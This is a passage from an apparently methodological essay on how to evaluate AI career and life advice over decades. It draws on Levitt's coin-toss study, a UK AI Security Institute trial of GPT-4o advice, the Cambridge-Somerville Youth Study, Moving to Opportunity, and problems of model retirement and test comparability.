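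The formula also assumes that nobody responds to advice by doing the opposite. Suppose the case for nursing persuades 30 percent of workers to enrol but deters another 10 percent who would otherwise have enrolled. If the degree is worth 10,000 to each person in the first group and 40,000 to each in the second, the average outcome changes by 0.30 × 10,000 − 0.10 × 40,000 = −1,000. Dividing by the net 20-percentage-point rise in enrolment gives −5,000, which makes the degree look harmful even though it would benefit everyone in both groups.

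Finally, the advice one person receives should not affect another person's outcome. This is a reasonable assumption for a few thousand workers spread across a country. But if an AI system sent hundreds of thousands of people into nursing, they would compete for the same places and might push down pay, and a small trial would not detect these effects.

Randomised trials of advice can run for years. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year trial at Georgia State University in which MAAPS, an advising programme that used student data, raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. This is the effect of being assigned the whole programme, so we can't tell from it how much any one recommendation contributed. The trial also stops at graduation, which our nurse reaches at 28.

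### A coin toss for major decisions

Researchers can rarely randomise anything that influences decisions as large as leaving a job, but Levitt (2020), in *Heads or Tails*, did so with a simulated coin toss. In January 2013 he opened a website for undecided people. Visitors picked a question, such as whether to quit a job or go back to school, filled in a short survey, and watched the coin toss. Heads usually meant making the change. He encouraged people who got heads to make the change within two months and asked the rest to make no change for at least that long.

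Levitt collected 22,511 usable coin tosses over about a year, including 2,186 about quitting a job and 1,203 about going back to school. He received 13,935 completed surveys at two months and 8,159 at six months. About 30 percent of participants had named a friend or relative who could confirm what they did.

On decisions that outside raters judged important, a coin landing heads raised the share of people who made the change by 11 percentage points at both surveys. On smaller matters, such as diets and hair dye, it raised the share by 36 points at two months. Levitt compared two estimates of how a change affected happiness on a ten-point scale. One was the gap between people who changed and people who didn't, after adjusting for age, income and other characteristics. The other used only the difference the coin made, as in the formula above.

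| Decision, at six months | Extra share who changed after heads | Happiness gap between changers and others | Estimate from the coin (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All important decisions | 11 points | 1.0 | 2.2 (0.7) |
| Quit my job | 7 points | 1.9 | 5.2 (2.3) |
| Break up | 16 points | 0.3 | 2.7 (1.3) |
| Go back to school | 13 points | 0.9 | 0.0 (1.3) |

Going back to school is the decision closest to the nursing question. People who went back were almost a point happier than those who didn't, and without the coin toss, an evaluator might have attributed the difference to studying. The estimate based on the coin toss is zero, but its 95 percent range runs from about −2.5 to +2.5, so studying could have made people much happier or much less happy. Six months is also very early to judge the effects of a degree.

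The job-quitting estimate is hard to take at face value. A rise of 5.2 points would take most people from miserable to delighted. Because the coin changed the decisions of only 7 percent of people, the formula multiplies both the difference in happiness and any chance error by about 14. For moving house, the coin shifted behaviour at two months by less than half a percentage point, and the estimated gain was 56 points on a ten-point scale, with a standard error of 451. The overall result for important decisions is more trustworthy because it pools many people, and it suggests that people who are undecided about a big change are often too cautious.

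The participants were mostly fans of Levitt's *Freakonomics* books and podcast, and tended to be young, male and highly educated. Many never returned a survey. Judging by the friends' reports, people who had followed the coin were 5 to 7 percentage points more likely to reply than those who had not. Levitt calculates that this could account for about a fifth of the coin's apparent influence on important decisions at two months, and 25 to 30 percent at six months. He found no sign that happy people who got heads were especially likely to reply, which would have been a more serious problem for the happiness estimates. He still had to assume that getting heads affected happiness only by leading people to make the change.

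Because a coin toss takes no account of the person asking, we learn about the changes people made from the study, but very little about good advice. The study does suggest how testing AI advice over only a few months could mislead. If Levitt is right, an adviser that recommended change to every undecided person would have done well at six months, even if it ignored their circumstances. Researchers could detect this by including a comparison group that receives a coin toss. Levitt also can't easily find out whether the gains lasted, because he thinks participants who have read about the results would no longer give reliable answers.

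### The UK AI Security Institute trial

Luettgau and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, ran an experiment with a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents. Each participant chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered some questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of nine conditions for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o.

In eight of the nine conditions, the model gave personal advice. These eight covered every combination of three settings: whether the model's instructions were minimal or safety-oriented, whether its advice was general or actionable, and whether it had access to the participant's details. The ninth condition was the control, a conversation about hobbies or interests. About 95 percent of participants came back two to three weeks later, and dropout was similar across conditions.

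In the trial, a separate program checked every message from GPT-4o and replaced any that looked harmful. Without it, 22 participants would have received at least one potentially harmful reply, and safety-oriented instructions did not noticeably reduce the rate of such replies. The trial therefore tested a filtered version of the model that ordinary users did not have.

At the follow-up, 75.6 percent of those who had received personal advice said they had followed it, compared with 59.5 percent of the control group. Fewer people reported following careers advice (64.8 percent) than health advice (73.0 percent). People were about as willing to follow high-stakes advice as trivial advice, at over 60 percent for both. But language models rated the stakes, and most participants had brought fairly minor problems.

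On the trial's combined well-being scale, the advice group scored 0.09 lower than the control group immediately after the conversation. At the follow-up it scored 0.02 lower, with a 95 percent range from −0.07 to 0.04, so any lasting difference in either direction was probably small. The later gain from giving the model personal details was 0.05.

The non-randomised comparison, between people who said they had followed the advice and people who said they had not, gives a different impression. Followers improved by 0.11 more than non-followers among people who received personal advice, and by 0.17 more in the hobby group, which was the control. Without the control group, an evaluator could easily have reported that AI advice works for people who take it. Followers in both groups also rated the advice about one point more helpful on a five-point scale.

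One explanation, as in the invented example, is that people who are ready to make changes both follow advice and feel better later. Luettgau and colleagues suggest another, that some people report following advice and feeling better because they think the researchers expect it. Acting on almost any suggestion may also do people good, whether it concerns their career or a hobby. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations because it randomised who received advice but could not randomise who followed it.

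### What 59.5 percent means

Six in ten people said they followed advice from a chat about hobbies, which seems odd. Some of them probably did, because GPT-4o made suggestions in those conversations too. A person who was told to try a new running route and then went for a run could honestly say she had followed the advice, but she might have gone running anyway. Someone else might say yes to seem cooperative. The researchers had only self-reports, and they acknowledge that faulty memory or a wish to look good could have affected the answers.

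The 75.6 percent figure is therefore a poor measure of how strongly AI advice influences people. The 16-point difference between the groups is a better measure, but still a rough one, because the two groups reported on different advice. The control figure doesn't measure how many people would have changed their diet or spoken to their manager without GPT-4o's suggestion.

For the same reason, we can't find the effect of following the advice by dividing the well-being difference by 0.16. That calculation is valid only if the conversation affects well-being solely through the actions it leads to. Talking about a hobby may cheer people up, and talking about a bad marriage may upset them, whatever either group does afterwards.

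An evaluator can do better by asking both groups about the same specific action and checking the answers. In Levitt's study, 61.1 percent of participants with important decisions reported at two months that they had done what the coin indicated, but their friends and relatives put the figure at 57.2 percent. Half would match the coin by chance, so the excess over chance was 11 points by the participants' reports and 7 by those of their friends and relatives. By six months the two sources roughly agreed. For the nursing degree, the evaluator could ask everyone whether they had enrolled and then check with the colleges.

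### How low adherence dilutes the effect

When advice changes the behavior of few people, its average effect is small even if following it matters a great deal. Suppose following the advice improves a person's outcome by 0.10 standard deviations, and take the 16-point difference as the share of people whose behavior the advice changed. The average effect of being assigned the advice is then 0.10 × 0.16 = 0.016 standard deviations. Under the earlier sample-size formula, a trial needs just over 60,000 people in each group to detect this effect, compared with 1,570 if the advice changed everyone's behavior.

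| Difference in the share who act | Effect of being assigned the advice | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 0.10 | 1,570 |
| 50 points | 0.05 | 6,280 |
| 16 points (UK trial) | 0.016 | about 61,000 |
| 11 points (Levitt's important decisions) | 0.011 | about 130,000 |

A trial may provide no evidence about the quality of advice if few people follow it. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot that gave randomly chosen caseworkers access to software recommending the best employment programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it. If such a pilot found no benefit, the reason could be that the recommendations were bad or only that hardly anyone used them.

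The difference may also shrink over time. Across all the decisions in Levitt's study, heads raised the share who had changed by 25 percentage points at two months but only 21 at six, partly because some people who got tails made the change later. Over thirty years, some workers who read the case for staying would enrol at 30 or 35. For those people, the trial would compare nursing now with nursing later, rather than with no nursing.

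The most practical remedy is to recruit people who are open to persuasion. Before the toss, Levitt asked participants how likely they were to follow the coin. Heads raised the share who made the change by 34 percentage points among those who thought they were likely to follow it, and by 10 among those who thought they were unlikely to. To detect the same effect on those who act, a trial of people like the first group would need about a twelfth as many participants as a trial of people like the second. The evaluator has to select them before randomising, because selecting afterwards would bring the confounding back, and the results would apply only to people of that kind. That limit is acceptable for the nursing question, because someone who has already decided has little use for the answer.

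### When nobody has randomised anything

Most people who ask an AI system about their careers will never be in a trial. An evaluator could still collect their conversations and life histories and try to adjust for differences between these people. A long advertising experiment offers some evidence about how far to trust such adjustments.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities about predicting the long-run effects of changes to digital services. It cites a 21-month experiment by Goli and others at Pandora, an American music-streaming service, that randomised how much advertising listeners received. The researchers could then check how close other methods came to the experiment's result.

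They tried several methods. Some adjusted for many known facts about each listener, and some followed the same listeners over time to remove constant differences between them. Others relied on accidental changes in the advertising listeners heard, using them much as Levitt used his coin. These methods often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, and sometimes the wrong sign, which would have made a harmful change look like an improvement or the reverse. The length of the wait also mattered, because effects after a year could be more than twice those at two months.

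We can't infer from the Pandora result how large the bias would be in a study of career advice, or in which direction. Confounding is probably worse for advice, because a company decides how many adverts its listeners hear, whereas a worker chooses to retrain, often for reasons that also affect how her life will go. A streaming company also has detailed records of what each listener did, while an evaluator will seldom know as much about a worker's motivation, family or health. The experiment ran for less than two years, so it can't show how any method would perform over thirty.

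Unrandomised estimates can still be useful. Sigerson and colleagues report that at two organisations, predictions built from unrandomised data tracked the long-term results of experiments well enough to guide decisions about which changes to launch. Those organisations could check their predictions against long-term experiments, but nobody has a thirty-year experiment on AI career advice. Until someone does, evaluators who find that people who followed an AI's advice are better off at 55 should treat this as weak evidence, even about whether the advice helped or harmed them.

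## Following people for decades

Randomly assigning workers to different answers allows a fair comparison at age 55 only if the evaluator still knows which answer each worker received and can find out what happened to nearly all of them. Few researchers have managed this for long. *Long-term follow-ups of experimental interventions* (Farrington and MacKenzie, 2013) cites a search for randomised experiments on crime with at least 100 people and at least ten years of follow-up. Researchers had completed only twelve by 2011, and the two longest had run for 36 and 38 years.

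### What has to be in place at the start

The evaluator needs a permanent list of who was assigned which answer. A second institution should hold a copy, because the staff who made the random assignments in 2026 will mostly have retired by 2056. Fitzpatrick, Perrier and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of Long-term Follow-up of Randomized Trial Participants*, found 113 medical trials that researchers had extended by linking the participants to routine records, such as death and cancer registries. In nine of them, the researchers no longer compared the randomly assigned groups, and so lost the main advantage of a randomized trial.

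Researchers had clearly planned the extension in only 19 of the 113 trials. Fitzpatrick and colleagues recommend asking every participant at the start for permission to link their records. Women who join the British trial described in *Improving outcomeS for Women diagnosed with early breast cancer* agree to up to 15 years of follow-up through hospital and death records, although the researchers still have to find the money for the later years. Our office worker would need to agree to let researchers access her tax, education and health records for thirty years, with the right to withdraw at any time.

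A participant will probably move house several times over the decades and may change her name. *Attrition in longitudinal randomized controlled trials* recommends collecting contact details for two or preferably three people who don't live with her. It also advises against treating one refusal as final, since someone in the middle of a divorce may be willing to talk a year later. Asking again matters in studies of career and marriage advice, because the people who stop answering may be the ones whose lives are going badly.

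Records kept by public services still cover people who have stopped responding to researchers. In two British trials of walking programmes, researchers measured 67 percent of participants again in person after three years in one trial and 76 percent after four years in the other. Family doctors' records supplied data on 98 percent of the same people at four years, according to *Effect of pedometer-based walking interventions on long-term health outcomes*, though only 82 percent had complete records for the whole period.

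Records are also far cheaper. *Post-trial follow-up methodology in large randomised controlled trials* (Llewellyn-Bennett, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) compares the costs that medical researchers had reported. Linked records cost one trial £0.46 per person per year, and clinic appointments cost another €413.60. At those rates, following 3,140 office workers for thirty years would cost about £43,000 through records or about €39 million through appointments. An annual questionnaire would probably fall somewhere between.

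But tax records don't show whether she regrets the night shifts, so the evaluator still has to ask about her goals and satisfaction. Records can also hide the loss of participants. A death registry lists only deaths, so a participant who emigrates and dies abroad may appear to be alive indefinitely.

The evaluator should preregister the main outcome for each review date before the trial starts. Later researchers can add measures that nobody thought of in 2026, as long as they label them as additions and don't replace the original outcomes.

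### When people disappear

Suppose 60 percent of the traced workers who were given the case for nursing are satisfied with their careers at 55, compared with 50 percent of those in a second group who were not. The true effect also depends on the people nobody could find. It would be lowest if every missing person in the first group were dissatisfied and every missing person in the second were satisfied, and highest if the reverse were true.

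| Share lost from each group | Lowest possible effect | Highest possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | +7.8 points | +11.8 points |
| 5% | +4.5 points | +14.5 points |
| 20% | −12 points | +28 points |

These ranges don't account for chance, which would widen them. The extremes are unlikely, and an evaluator can narrow the range using what is known about the missing people, such as their last reported job. The evaluator should choose how to do this in advance, because with a fifth of the sample missing, different reasonable guesses about those people could make the advice look good or bad.

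### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

The longest follow-up of this kind began with Richard Clarke Cabot, a Harvard physician who wanted to know whether a steady friendship with an adult could keep boys out of crime. From 1935 his staff recruited boys aged 5 to 13 from working-class parts of Cambridge and Somerville, Massachusetts. They chose similar numbers of "difficult" and "average" boys, so that taking part would not mark a boy as a future criminal. Psychologists rated 650 boys on 142 characteristics, including health, aggressiveness and father's job, and matched them in 325 pairs (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019, *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*). A coin toss picked one boy in each pair for counselling.

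The programme started in June 1939. Counsellors visited each boy about twice a month, for five and a half years on average. They took the boys on trips, tutored them, encouraged them to go to church and advised their families. *Consideration of Some Effects of a Counseling Program* (McCord, 1981) reports that over half the boys had tutoring, more than 100 received medical or psychiatric attention, and almost half went to summer camp. The other boys received no special services.

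The random assignment was not perfect. The staff matched eight boys after the programme had begun, and they put 40 brothers in whichever group the first brother had joined. In 1942, when petrol was rationed, they cut the study to 253 pairs, or 506 boys. They dropped both members of a pair together, which kept the groups equal in size, but one reason for dropping a pair was that the counselled boy had been uncooperative. The remaining counselled boys were therefore selected partly for being cooperative, while their partners were not, which would tend to make the programme look better than it was.

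| Follow-up | Average age | Result for the counselled group |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | about 19 | No measured effect on offending |
| 1956 | about 27 | No measured effect on offending |
| 1975–79 | mid-forties | Worse on several outcomes |
| 2016–18 | late eighties, for those still alive | No significant difference in deaths |

The criminologist Joan McCord ran the third follow-up. By 1979 she had found records for 494 of the 506 men, or 98 percent, and 347 men had given interviews or received questionnaires. The counselled men did better on none of the outcomes, and Northeastern University, where the study is now based, lists those on which they did significantly worse. They were more likely to have symptoms of alcoholism, signs of mental illness, and stress-related disorders such as high blood pressure. More of them died before 35, and more said their work was unsatisfying. Among men who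 had committed any crime, the counselled were more likely to have committed another.

McCord also combined the most serious results into one measure, which counted a man if he had been convicted of a serious crime, died before 35, or been diagnosed with alcoholism, schizophrenia or manic depression. Forty-two percent of the counselled men met at least one of these conditions, against 32 percent of the others. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap of ten points or more about one time in fifty.

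### What the men thought of it

NZ Skeptics' *Is Counselling Useful?* (1995) reports that about two-thirds of the counselled men felt the programme had been helpful and had improved their lives, and that most had fond memories of their counsellors. McCord's *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects* (1978) compared these opinions with the measured outcomes and concluded that the programme had had negative side effects.

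Their opinions are an example of a *hindsight rating*, a judgement made after the consequences have appeared. Even after thirty years of consequences, their ratings may not have been much better than immediate ones, because each man knew only the life in which he had a counsellor, and could easily remember the trips and the kindness.

The men's opinions and the measured outcomes can both be partly right. Most of the counselled men had none of the serious problems in McCord's combined measure. Some may have gained things she didn't measure, such as a happier few years at school, and a boy can enjoy a friendship that does him no good later. Even so, an evaluator with only the men's opinions would have recommended the programme. An evaluator should ask the nurse at 55 whether the advice helped her, because her answer matters in its own right, but should not use it to estimate the advice's effect.

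### Explanations for the harm

One explanation, which McCord suggested and Gottfredson (2010) recounts in *Deviancy training*, is that boys at summer camp may have bragged about breaking rules and encouraged each other to break more. Many of the boys had been referred for difficult behaviour, so the programme may have brought together boys who would otherwise have spent their summers apart. But boys were not randomly assigned to camp. If the counsellors sent the boys they were most worried about, those boys might have done worse anyway.

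McCord's other explanation applies more directly to advice. She thought the counsellors had raised the boys' expectations without giving them the means to fulfil those expectations, and that the disappointment contributed to the drinking and the crime. An AI adviser could do the same to a worker by describing a satisfying career in nursing when she can't afford the second year of fees. The explanation fits the finding that counselled men were less satisfied with their work, but McCord proposed it after the results were in and could have fitted a different explanation to different results.

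In *Examining the Iatrogenic Effects of the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study* (iatrogenic effects are harms caused by a treatment), Zane, Welsh and Zimmerman (2016) reviewed the leading explanations and concluded that no single one accounts for the harm. To learn why advice failed, an evaluator would also have to randomise its parts, as the UK AI Security Institute did with its instructions to GPT-4o.

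### Was the harm real?

McCord examined many outcomes, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Heavy drinking, crime, mental illness and early death often occur in the same man, so a few unlucky men in one group could have produced several of the results at once. This weakens the usual argument that chance differences should go both ways, whereas all the significant ones here went against the counselled men. The combined measure avoids the overlap by counting each man once, but McCord put it together in the 1970s, when she could already see how the men had turned out.

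The groups also differed slightly before the programme began. Welsh and colleagues report that 31 percent of the counselled boys were growing up without their father, against 23 percent of the others. A difference like this can arise by chance even with careful matching, but it could account for some of the later gap if boys without fathers were more likely to get into trouble.

Zimmerman, Welsh and Zane raise another doubt in a conference paper. When McCord could not find one member of a pair, she kept the other in the analysis, which lost part of the benefit of matching. They add that results may vary with how researchers measure offending. But the missing men can't explain much of the gap between the groups, because only five were from the counselled group and seven from the other. If none of the five had a serious problem and all of the seven did, the gap in the combined measure would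 shrink from ten points to about seven. A gap that small could be chance by the usual standard, but it would still count against the programme.

The fourth follow-up tested whether one part of the harm, the higher mortality seen in middle age, had persisted. Welsh and colleagues searched death records, obituaries and genealogy websites 72 years after the programme ended, when 446 of the 506 men had died. In the 235 pairs where they could trace both men, 220 counselled men and 210 of their partners were dead. The *relative risk*, which is the counselled men's death rate divided by their partners', was 1.05, with a 95 percent interval from 0.99 to 1.11. Chance could explain the difference, and Welsh and colleagues conclude that the higher mortality did not persist.

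This result offers limited reassurance, because the relative risk will be exactly 1 once everyone in both groups has died, even if one group died decades earlier. Age at death is a better measure, and the median was 69 for the counselled men and 70 for the others. At any given age, the counselled men's death rate was about 18 percent higher, with an interval from 2 percent lower to 41 percent higher, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a fairly serious one.

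An excess of deaths before 35 can't disappear with time. The earlier finding must have rested on very few men, because only 32 men across both groups died before 40 (18 counselled and 14 not). It may have been chance. Welsh and colleagues say they cannot tell why the two follow-ups differ. They did not look at crime into old age, and their death records contain no evidence about job satisfaction. The most reasonable reading is that five years of well-meant counselling produced no measured benefit and probably did some harm by middle age.

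### Moving to Opportunity

The second case began in the 1990s, when the organisers of an American experiment called Moving to Opportunity offered vouchers to randomly chosen poor families in five cities to help them move to better neighbourhoods. Farrington and MacKenzie summarise a study by Sciandra and others that followed 4,643 young people through ten years of arrest records. Those who moved committed fewer violent crimes in the first four years, but the difference then shrank. An evaluator who stopped after four years would have reported a lasting drop in violent crime.

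Earnings changed in the opposite way. Early studies found that moving had done little for the parents' pay. *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children* (2016), by the economists Raj Chetty, Nathaniel Hendren and Lawrence Katz, later used tax records to see how the children had done as adults. Some families had received a voucher that they could use only in a low-poverty area. Children who moved with this voucher, and were under 13 when their families joined the experiment, earned about 31 percent more in their mid-twenties than similar children in the control group. Those who were 13 or older gained nothing and may have lost a little. The researchers chose the cutoff, so the exact age matters less than the general pattern that younger children gained more.

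Nobody could have seen this in the early earnings figures. A child who moved at 6 in 1996 was still at school in 2006. The first children to reach working age had moved as teenagers, and that group did not benefit. Even among the younger children, the gap in pay was small at about age 20 and widened through their twenties, partly because more of them went to college and students earn little. The parents' pay was available years earlier, but it was the wrong measure because moving helped their younger children instead.

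### Choosing the review dates

Early and late results can disagree in either direction. Fitzpatrick and colleagues found 16 analyses in which a treatment did significant harm during extended follow-up, and in 14 of them the harm had not been significant in the original trial. Benefits emerged late in 21 analyses and disappeared in 12. Researchers probably extend the trials they find most interesting, so these proportions may not hold for trials in general. Some effects do last. Researchers in the Perry Preschool Program randomly assigned 123 young children to preschool or a control group, and Farrington and MacKenzie report that the benefits were still visible between the ages of 28 and 40.

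The evaluator should therefore base review dates on when each effect could first appear, and write down what to expect at each date. The following timetable for the nursing degree is based on the earlier figures.

| Age | What the evaluator can check | Expected running total, compared with the office job |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | Whether she enrolled and graduated | 120,000 behind |
| 30 | Whether she works as a nurse, and her yearly pay | 104,000 behind |
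| 35 | Her back, her family life, and whether she owns a flat | 64,000 behind |
| 43 | Whether the degree has paid for itself | Level |
| 55 | All the main outcomes | 96,000 ahead |

A shortfall of 104,000 at 30 would then be as expected, but one of 150,000 would be a warning. Farrington and MacKenzie recommend reporting each period separately, because a running total can stay favourable long after an effect has faded. For the nurse, a running total would hide a gain, because it stays negative for 15 years after her pay overtakes the office wage.

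The dates for measuring outcomes should also suit different kinds of people. A 45-year-old who takes the same degree has fewer years to recover its cost, and combining her results with those of the 25-year-olds could hide a benefit to the younger group. The same could have happened with the children in Moving to Opportunity.

Only the review at 55 should decide whether the advice succeeded, since every extra test is another chance of a false alarm. The earlier reviews can still reveal dangers. If the nurses' backs are much worse than the office workers' at 35, the evaluator ought to tell the nurses. A warning would change how some of them live and make the results at 55 harder to interpret, so the evaluator should decide beforehand how much harm would justify one.

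### Results that arrive too late

Studies that follow people for decades finish too late to help decide whether to release a particular model. A result in 2056 is no use to someone choosing an adviser in 2026, and developers will have replaced the model many times in between. The Cambridge-Somerville men were in their forties before anybody found signs of harm, and by then individual counselling for children at risk was becoming a standard part of social work.

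Evaluators can also use a long follow-up to find out which quick methods work. They can record users' ratings, experts' opinions and early measurements in 2026, then check in 2056 which came closest to the measured effect. People could then apply the better methods to whatever advisers exist by then. Cambridge-Somerville is already a warning against relying on participants' satisfaction, and Moving to Opportunity against relying on the first few years of arrests or on parents' pay.

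Evaluators can also go back to people who took part in trials of human advice years ago, such as the students in Georgia State University's advising programme, and look up their later earnings if the law and the original consent allow it. One of the trials that Fitzpatrick and colleagues found tested a tuberculosis vaccine. It began in 1935, and researchers traced its participants through records 55 years later. A similar search for old trials of career or financial advice could produce some answers within a few years.

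These answers would come from human advisers in earlier labour markets, so they might not hold for an AI system. A single trial also tests each quick method only once, so a method could match the result by luck. Evaluators would need late results from many trials, covering several kinds of advice, to judge how far to trust any quick method.

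## Keeping tests comparable while models, people and times change

To find out whether advice is improving, an evaluator has to test it more than once. Suppose an AI adviser answers the nursing question and 499 others in 2026 and scores 70 out of 100 on average. In 2031 the evaluator runs the test again and the score is 78. The adviser may have improved, but the score may also have risen because different people asked the questions, the wording changed, or a different grader marked the answers. Two tests are *comparable* if they differ only in the thing the evaluator wants to compare.

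### Five things that can change

| What changes | How the change shows | What can hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The model and its instructions | The same question gets a different kind of answer | An archived copy of the model, with its exact version, settings and instructions |
| The users | The overall average moves, but the averages within each age or income group don't | Weighting every round to the same mix of people |
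| The questions | A model that hasn't changed scores higher or lower on the new set | A set of questions that every round shares |
| The graders | Old answers get different marks the second time | Marking old and new answers together |
| The world | Advice that used to help people now leaves them worse off | Nothing, though the evaluator can compare people who asked in the same year |

A change in the mix of users can shift the average score substantially. Suppose the adviser scores 75 with young people and 60 with older people in both 2026 and 2031. If young people make up 80 percent of users in 2026 and 50 percent in 2031, the average falls from 72 to 67.5, although neither group gets worse advice. Weighting the 2031 results to the 2026 mix brings the average back to 72. Weighting can correct only for characteristics that the evaluator recorded, and it can't account for people who didn't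 take part. Sigerson and colleagues warn that short experiments on online platforms include too many heavy users and can miss people who don't visit during the test.

People may also learn to ask better questions. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) had about 1,000 American adults write their own requests for financial advice, gave the requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and simulated the lives of people who followed the answers. Requests from people who had already used AI for financial guidance led to about 5 percent more simulated wealth at age 60 than requests from people who had not. If experience improved the requests, advice could get better over the years with no change in the model.

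The researchers also gave the same requests to Google's Gemini 3 Flash and to GPT-5.6 Terra, a later OpenAI model, and got similar main results. If they had collected new requests for each model, a change in the requests could have hidden a real difference between the models or produced a false one.

The trial by Luettgau and colleagues shows how much the choice of grader can matter. To find a program that could pick out harmful advice, the researchers tested several on answers that doctors, coaches and counsellors had already rated. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, sorted 77 percent of the answers correctly before the researchers trained it for the task and 96 percent afterwards. GPT-4o sorted 93 percent correctly. An evaluator who switched between these graders from one round to the next could find a different amount of harmful advice in identical transcripts.

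### How quickly advisers disappear

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many standard tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and the summer of 2026, and models held it for a median of about seven weeks. At that pace, more than 200 models would hold the lead while our office worker aged from 25 to 55.

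Few people change advisers every time a new model takes the lead, so it matters more to them when developers withdraw old models. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, 21 months after its release, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. GPT-5.1 followed on 11 March, four months after its release. Even someone who kept each model for 21 months would use about 17 models in thirty years.

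Researchers usually use models through a separate service for programmers, where OpenAI keeps dated versions available for longer. Luettgau and colleagues used the GPT-4o version of 13 May 2024 and posted their paper in November 2025. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as that version's shutdown date, so other researchers had eleven months to repeat the trial with the same version.

Choukhmane and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to convert GPT-5.2's written advice into amounts of money. GPT-5.2 will outlast GPT-5 mini, which as of November 2026 was due to shut down on 11 December, less than five months after the date on the paper. OpenAI had announced no shutdown date for GPT-5.2. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. It came out on 11 June, two weeks after Anthropic released Opus 4.8.

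OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. Yet it gave only three months' notice for the two later versions of GPT-4o, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. OpenAI says some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown by arranging dedicated capacity, but an evaluator can't plan a thirty-year study around that possibility.

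Testing tools disappear too. OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform, which developers used to test models, to close on 30 November 2026. The platform's graders and the service that stored developers' reusable instructions were due to close on the same day. Evaluators should therefore keep their own copies of the adviser's instructions and the marking scheme.

### Experiments on an adviser that keeps changing

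So far the office worker has had one conversation, at 25. Many people will consult an AI adviser for years, so an evaluator might randomly give half of a group of 25-year-olds access to one until they are 55, then compare the two halves. The adviser would change many times during the trial. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it moved existing conversations to newer models, so a participant could have continued an old conversation with a different model.

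Online companies already run experiments of this kind. They withhold a new feature from some users and keep refining it for everyone else. Sigerson and colleagues point out that the result then reflects a whole sequence of changes. They write the outcome for person *i* at time *t* as

*Y*<sub>*i*,*t*</sub>(*Z*<sub>1</sub>, *Z*<sub>2</sub>, …, *Z*<sub>*t*</sub>)

where *Z*<sub>1</sub> is what the person received in the first period, *Z*<sub>2</sub> what they received in the second, and so on. The experiment compares one complete sequence with another.

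Suppose the adviser's 2026 version recommends the nursing degree, and its 2034 version persuades the nurse to take a badly paid job in hospital administration. If people with access to the adviser end up 20,000 richer on average, the first piece of advice may have gained them 50,000 and the second lost them 30,000, but the evaluator can't tell from the final figure. The second piece of advice also makes sense only for someone who followed the first, so the total effect may not be the sum of two separate effects.

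An AI adviser can change even if no programmer modifies it, because some systems learn from their users by trying several options and then choosing the successful ones more often. An evaluator could prevent this by training the experimental version only on data from people in the experiment. But Sigerson and colleagues note that this separation can make the experimental version behave differently from the one the public eventually gets.

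A trial of a changing adviser is still useful to a government deciding whether to offer an AI careers service, because that service would also change over the years. The trial provides much weaker evidence about any single version, though. To learn about one update, the evaluator could give it to a random half of the participants at once and to the other half a year later, so that for a year the two halves would differ only in which version they had. But a year is too short to see what an update does to anyone's career, and a longer delay would leave half the participants with an outdated adviser. Sigerson and colleagues list separating the effects of individual updates, and of the interactions between them, among the unsolved problems.

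### Whether findings carry over to a later period

Suppose a trial runs from 2026 to 2056 and finds clear evidence that advice to become a nurse made people richer. A 25-year-old who reads the result that year and becomes a nurse will be 55 in 2086, and all the trial's evidence about nursing careers will come from before her own began.

In *Knowledge Decays*, Munger discusses this problem as *temporal validity*, or whether a finding will hold in a future setting. He argues that people need to know about a setting before they can apply a finding to it, and nobody can know about the future. He uses "knowledge decay" for the errors that build up as the things researchers study change. He thinks that most social science has more pressing sources of error, but that the internet changes so fast that decay is a first-order problem for research on online behaviour.

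Chatbot advice involves both fast and slow change, since how people use chatbots can shift within months, while the value of a nursing degree may shift over decades. A passage from a 2026 paper by Munger, quoted in a reader's comment on Rubin's blog, compares the pace of an experiment with how fast the thing being studied changes. A laptop hardly changes while its owner reinstalls a driver, but pay can change in every year of a nursing career.

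Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues (2024), in *Gnostic notes on temporal validity*, reply that scientists routinely rely on assumptions to draw conclusions where experiments are impossible. One is temporal stability, as in Holland's example of the light switch. They accept that this assumption is generally strong but think it is reasonable in some settings.

For career advice, the assumption is more reasonable for some parts of the answer than for others. On the earlier figures, the nurse is 120,000 behind when she graduates at 28, and she then works for 27 years before the evaluation at 55. She breaks even by then if nursing pays at least 120,000 / 27, or about 4,400, a year more than the office job. In 2026 the difference was 8,000. If it has fallen to 2,000 by 2056 and stays there, the same degree would leave a new student 66,000 behind at 55.

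The recommendation to take the degree would then be out of date, but the method of comparing extra pay with the cost would still work with new figures for fees, wages and retirement age. An evaluator should therefore record the figures an answer relied on, so that later readers can check whether they still hold. This is harder for the parts of the advice that depend on how people feel, because nobody has a formula for how much someone in 2056 will mind working nights.

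An evaluator can also start a new trial every five years, each with its own randomly chosen comparison group. If the advice's effect at age 30, measured against each trial's comparison group, is about the same for nurses who enrolled in 2031 as for those who enrolled in 2026, the finding may be fairly stable. The evaluator shouldn't compare the two groups of nurses directly, because one might have graduated during a recession and the other during a boom. Similar early results don't guarantee similar late ones, and methods that predict late outcomes from early ones also have to assume that the groups are comparable in this respect.

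### When millions of people get the same advice

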